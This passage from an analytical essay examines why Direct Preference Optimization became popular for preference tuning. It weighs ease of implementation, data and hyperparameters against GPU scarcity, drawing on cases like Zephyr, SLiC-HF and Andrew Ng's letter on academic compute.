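Lambert calls DPO a breakthrough in the accessibility of RLHF research. Accessible can mean cheaper or easier, and people explaining DPO's popularity at the time mostly meant easier. In the lecture slides *Life after DPO*, Lambert (2024) gave two reasons to expect more DPO models than any other kind: the method is extremely simple to implement, and it scales well with existing libraries for training across many GPUs. EleutherAI added DPO to GPT-NeoX, its software for training large models, and its *RLHF and RLAIF in GPT-NeoX* attributes the method's wide use to ease of use and stable training.

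These reasons fit Hooker's (2020) argument in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even when it is no better than its rivals. By 2023, SFT libraries could split a model across GPUs and compute the probabilities of a given text in parallel, and DPO needs little else. PPO also needs to generate text during training, which the open libraries of the time did slowly.

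Hooker's argument implies that a change of tools can change which method wins. Open groups did return to reinforcement learning after faster sampling and GRPO became available, but most did so only after DeepSeek-R1 was released, so the tools may not be the only cause. The argument is also hard to refute, since almost any popular method suits the tools of its day.

The months after DPO's release give a rough test of which shortage mattered most. The instructions for the Rafailov team's code include an example run from June 2023. The code accepted any language model in Hugging Face's format and automatically downloaded three public preference datasets, including Anthropic's dialogues. The team estimated that adding another dataset would take about ten minutes at most. Anyone with four A100s could have used the code to train a small chat model that summer.

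Zephyr-β appeared only in October. Hardware had changed little since DPO's release, but open groups had gained UltraFeedback and a learning rate that worked. Once DPO had removed the need for reinforcement learning code, a lack of suitable data and settings seems to have held people back more than a lack of GPUs did. This is a single episode, and the effect of the data is hard to separate from that of the learning rate.

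In explaining why they chose DPO for Zephyr, Tunstall and colleagues wrote that their approach, unlike PPO, needed neither human annotation nor sampling. DPO does remove the sampling, but they avoided human annotation by using GPT-4's ratings. They could have trained a reward model on the same ratings and then run PPO, much as Dubois and colleagues had done with simulated labels.

A shortage of hardware also does not explain why groups preferred DPO to SLiC-HF. The direct version of SLiC-HF did not keep a reference model in memory, so a group with few GPUs had at least as much reason to choose it as DPO.

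Rich companies such as Meta and Nvidia used DPO, which suggests that it was not mainly a remedy for limited resources. According to Recall's summary of the DPO researchers' lecture, Mistral relied on DPO alone for learning from preferences. Lambert recalls that people "both getting started and in top labs" were benefiting from it.

Lambert and Timbers describe a divide in 2024 between open recipes, which used DPO, and closed ones, which did not. Meta's Llama 3 was among the open models, so the divide was not between rich and poor developers. A likelier explanation is that the closed laboratories had spent years building reinforcement learning systems that worked, while everyone else, including some very large companies, had less to lose by choosing DPO, the simpler method.

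### Academic research beyond this case

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, used DPO as an example of how far "deep thinking with only modest computational resources" can go in *Outstanding Research Without Massive Compute*, a letter he wrote a few weeks after the December 2023 NeurIPS conference. He says people often ask him whether universities can still do leading research on language models without the computing power of large companies, and he answers that they obviously can.

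Ng claims that modest resources were enough, not that they helped, and DPO offers little evidence that they did. But the resources were modest only for the last step, since others had already paid for pretraining the models and for the human labels.

DPO is therefore not much of an exception to the general findings on academic computing. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found that purely academic teams had become less common in the most compute-intensive research, especially on foundation models, and that academics were turning to pretrained models from industry. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) asked academic researchers which GPUs they could use and measured how long pretraining would take on them. Both studies are mainly about the cost of building large models from scratch, which the DPO team avoided, as most groups working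 on preference tuning do. Neither study shows that the team was short of GPUs for the work it did.

Ng also suspects that DPO would have drawn much more attention if a large AI company had published it. SLiC-HF is one case against this, since it came from Google and was used far less. DPO had also begun to spread before the publicity from the conference and Ng's letter, as Zephyr and Tülu 2 had both already appeared.

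A single success cannot show that scarcity makes researchers more inventive, because the many poorly equipped groups that tried something and failed are mostly unrecorded. The wider family of methods offers a slightly better sample. The earlier comparison covered nine alternatives to PPO that appeared between February 2023 and May 2024, and three of them came from teams that included researchers from Alibaba, Google or Google DeepMind. Researchers with plenty of hardware were therefore working on the same problem. Nobody has counted how many people at each kind of institution were trying, so it is unknown whether the other teams did better than their numbers would predict.
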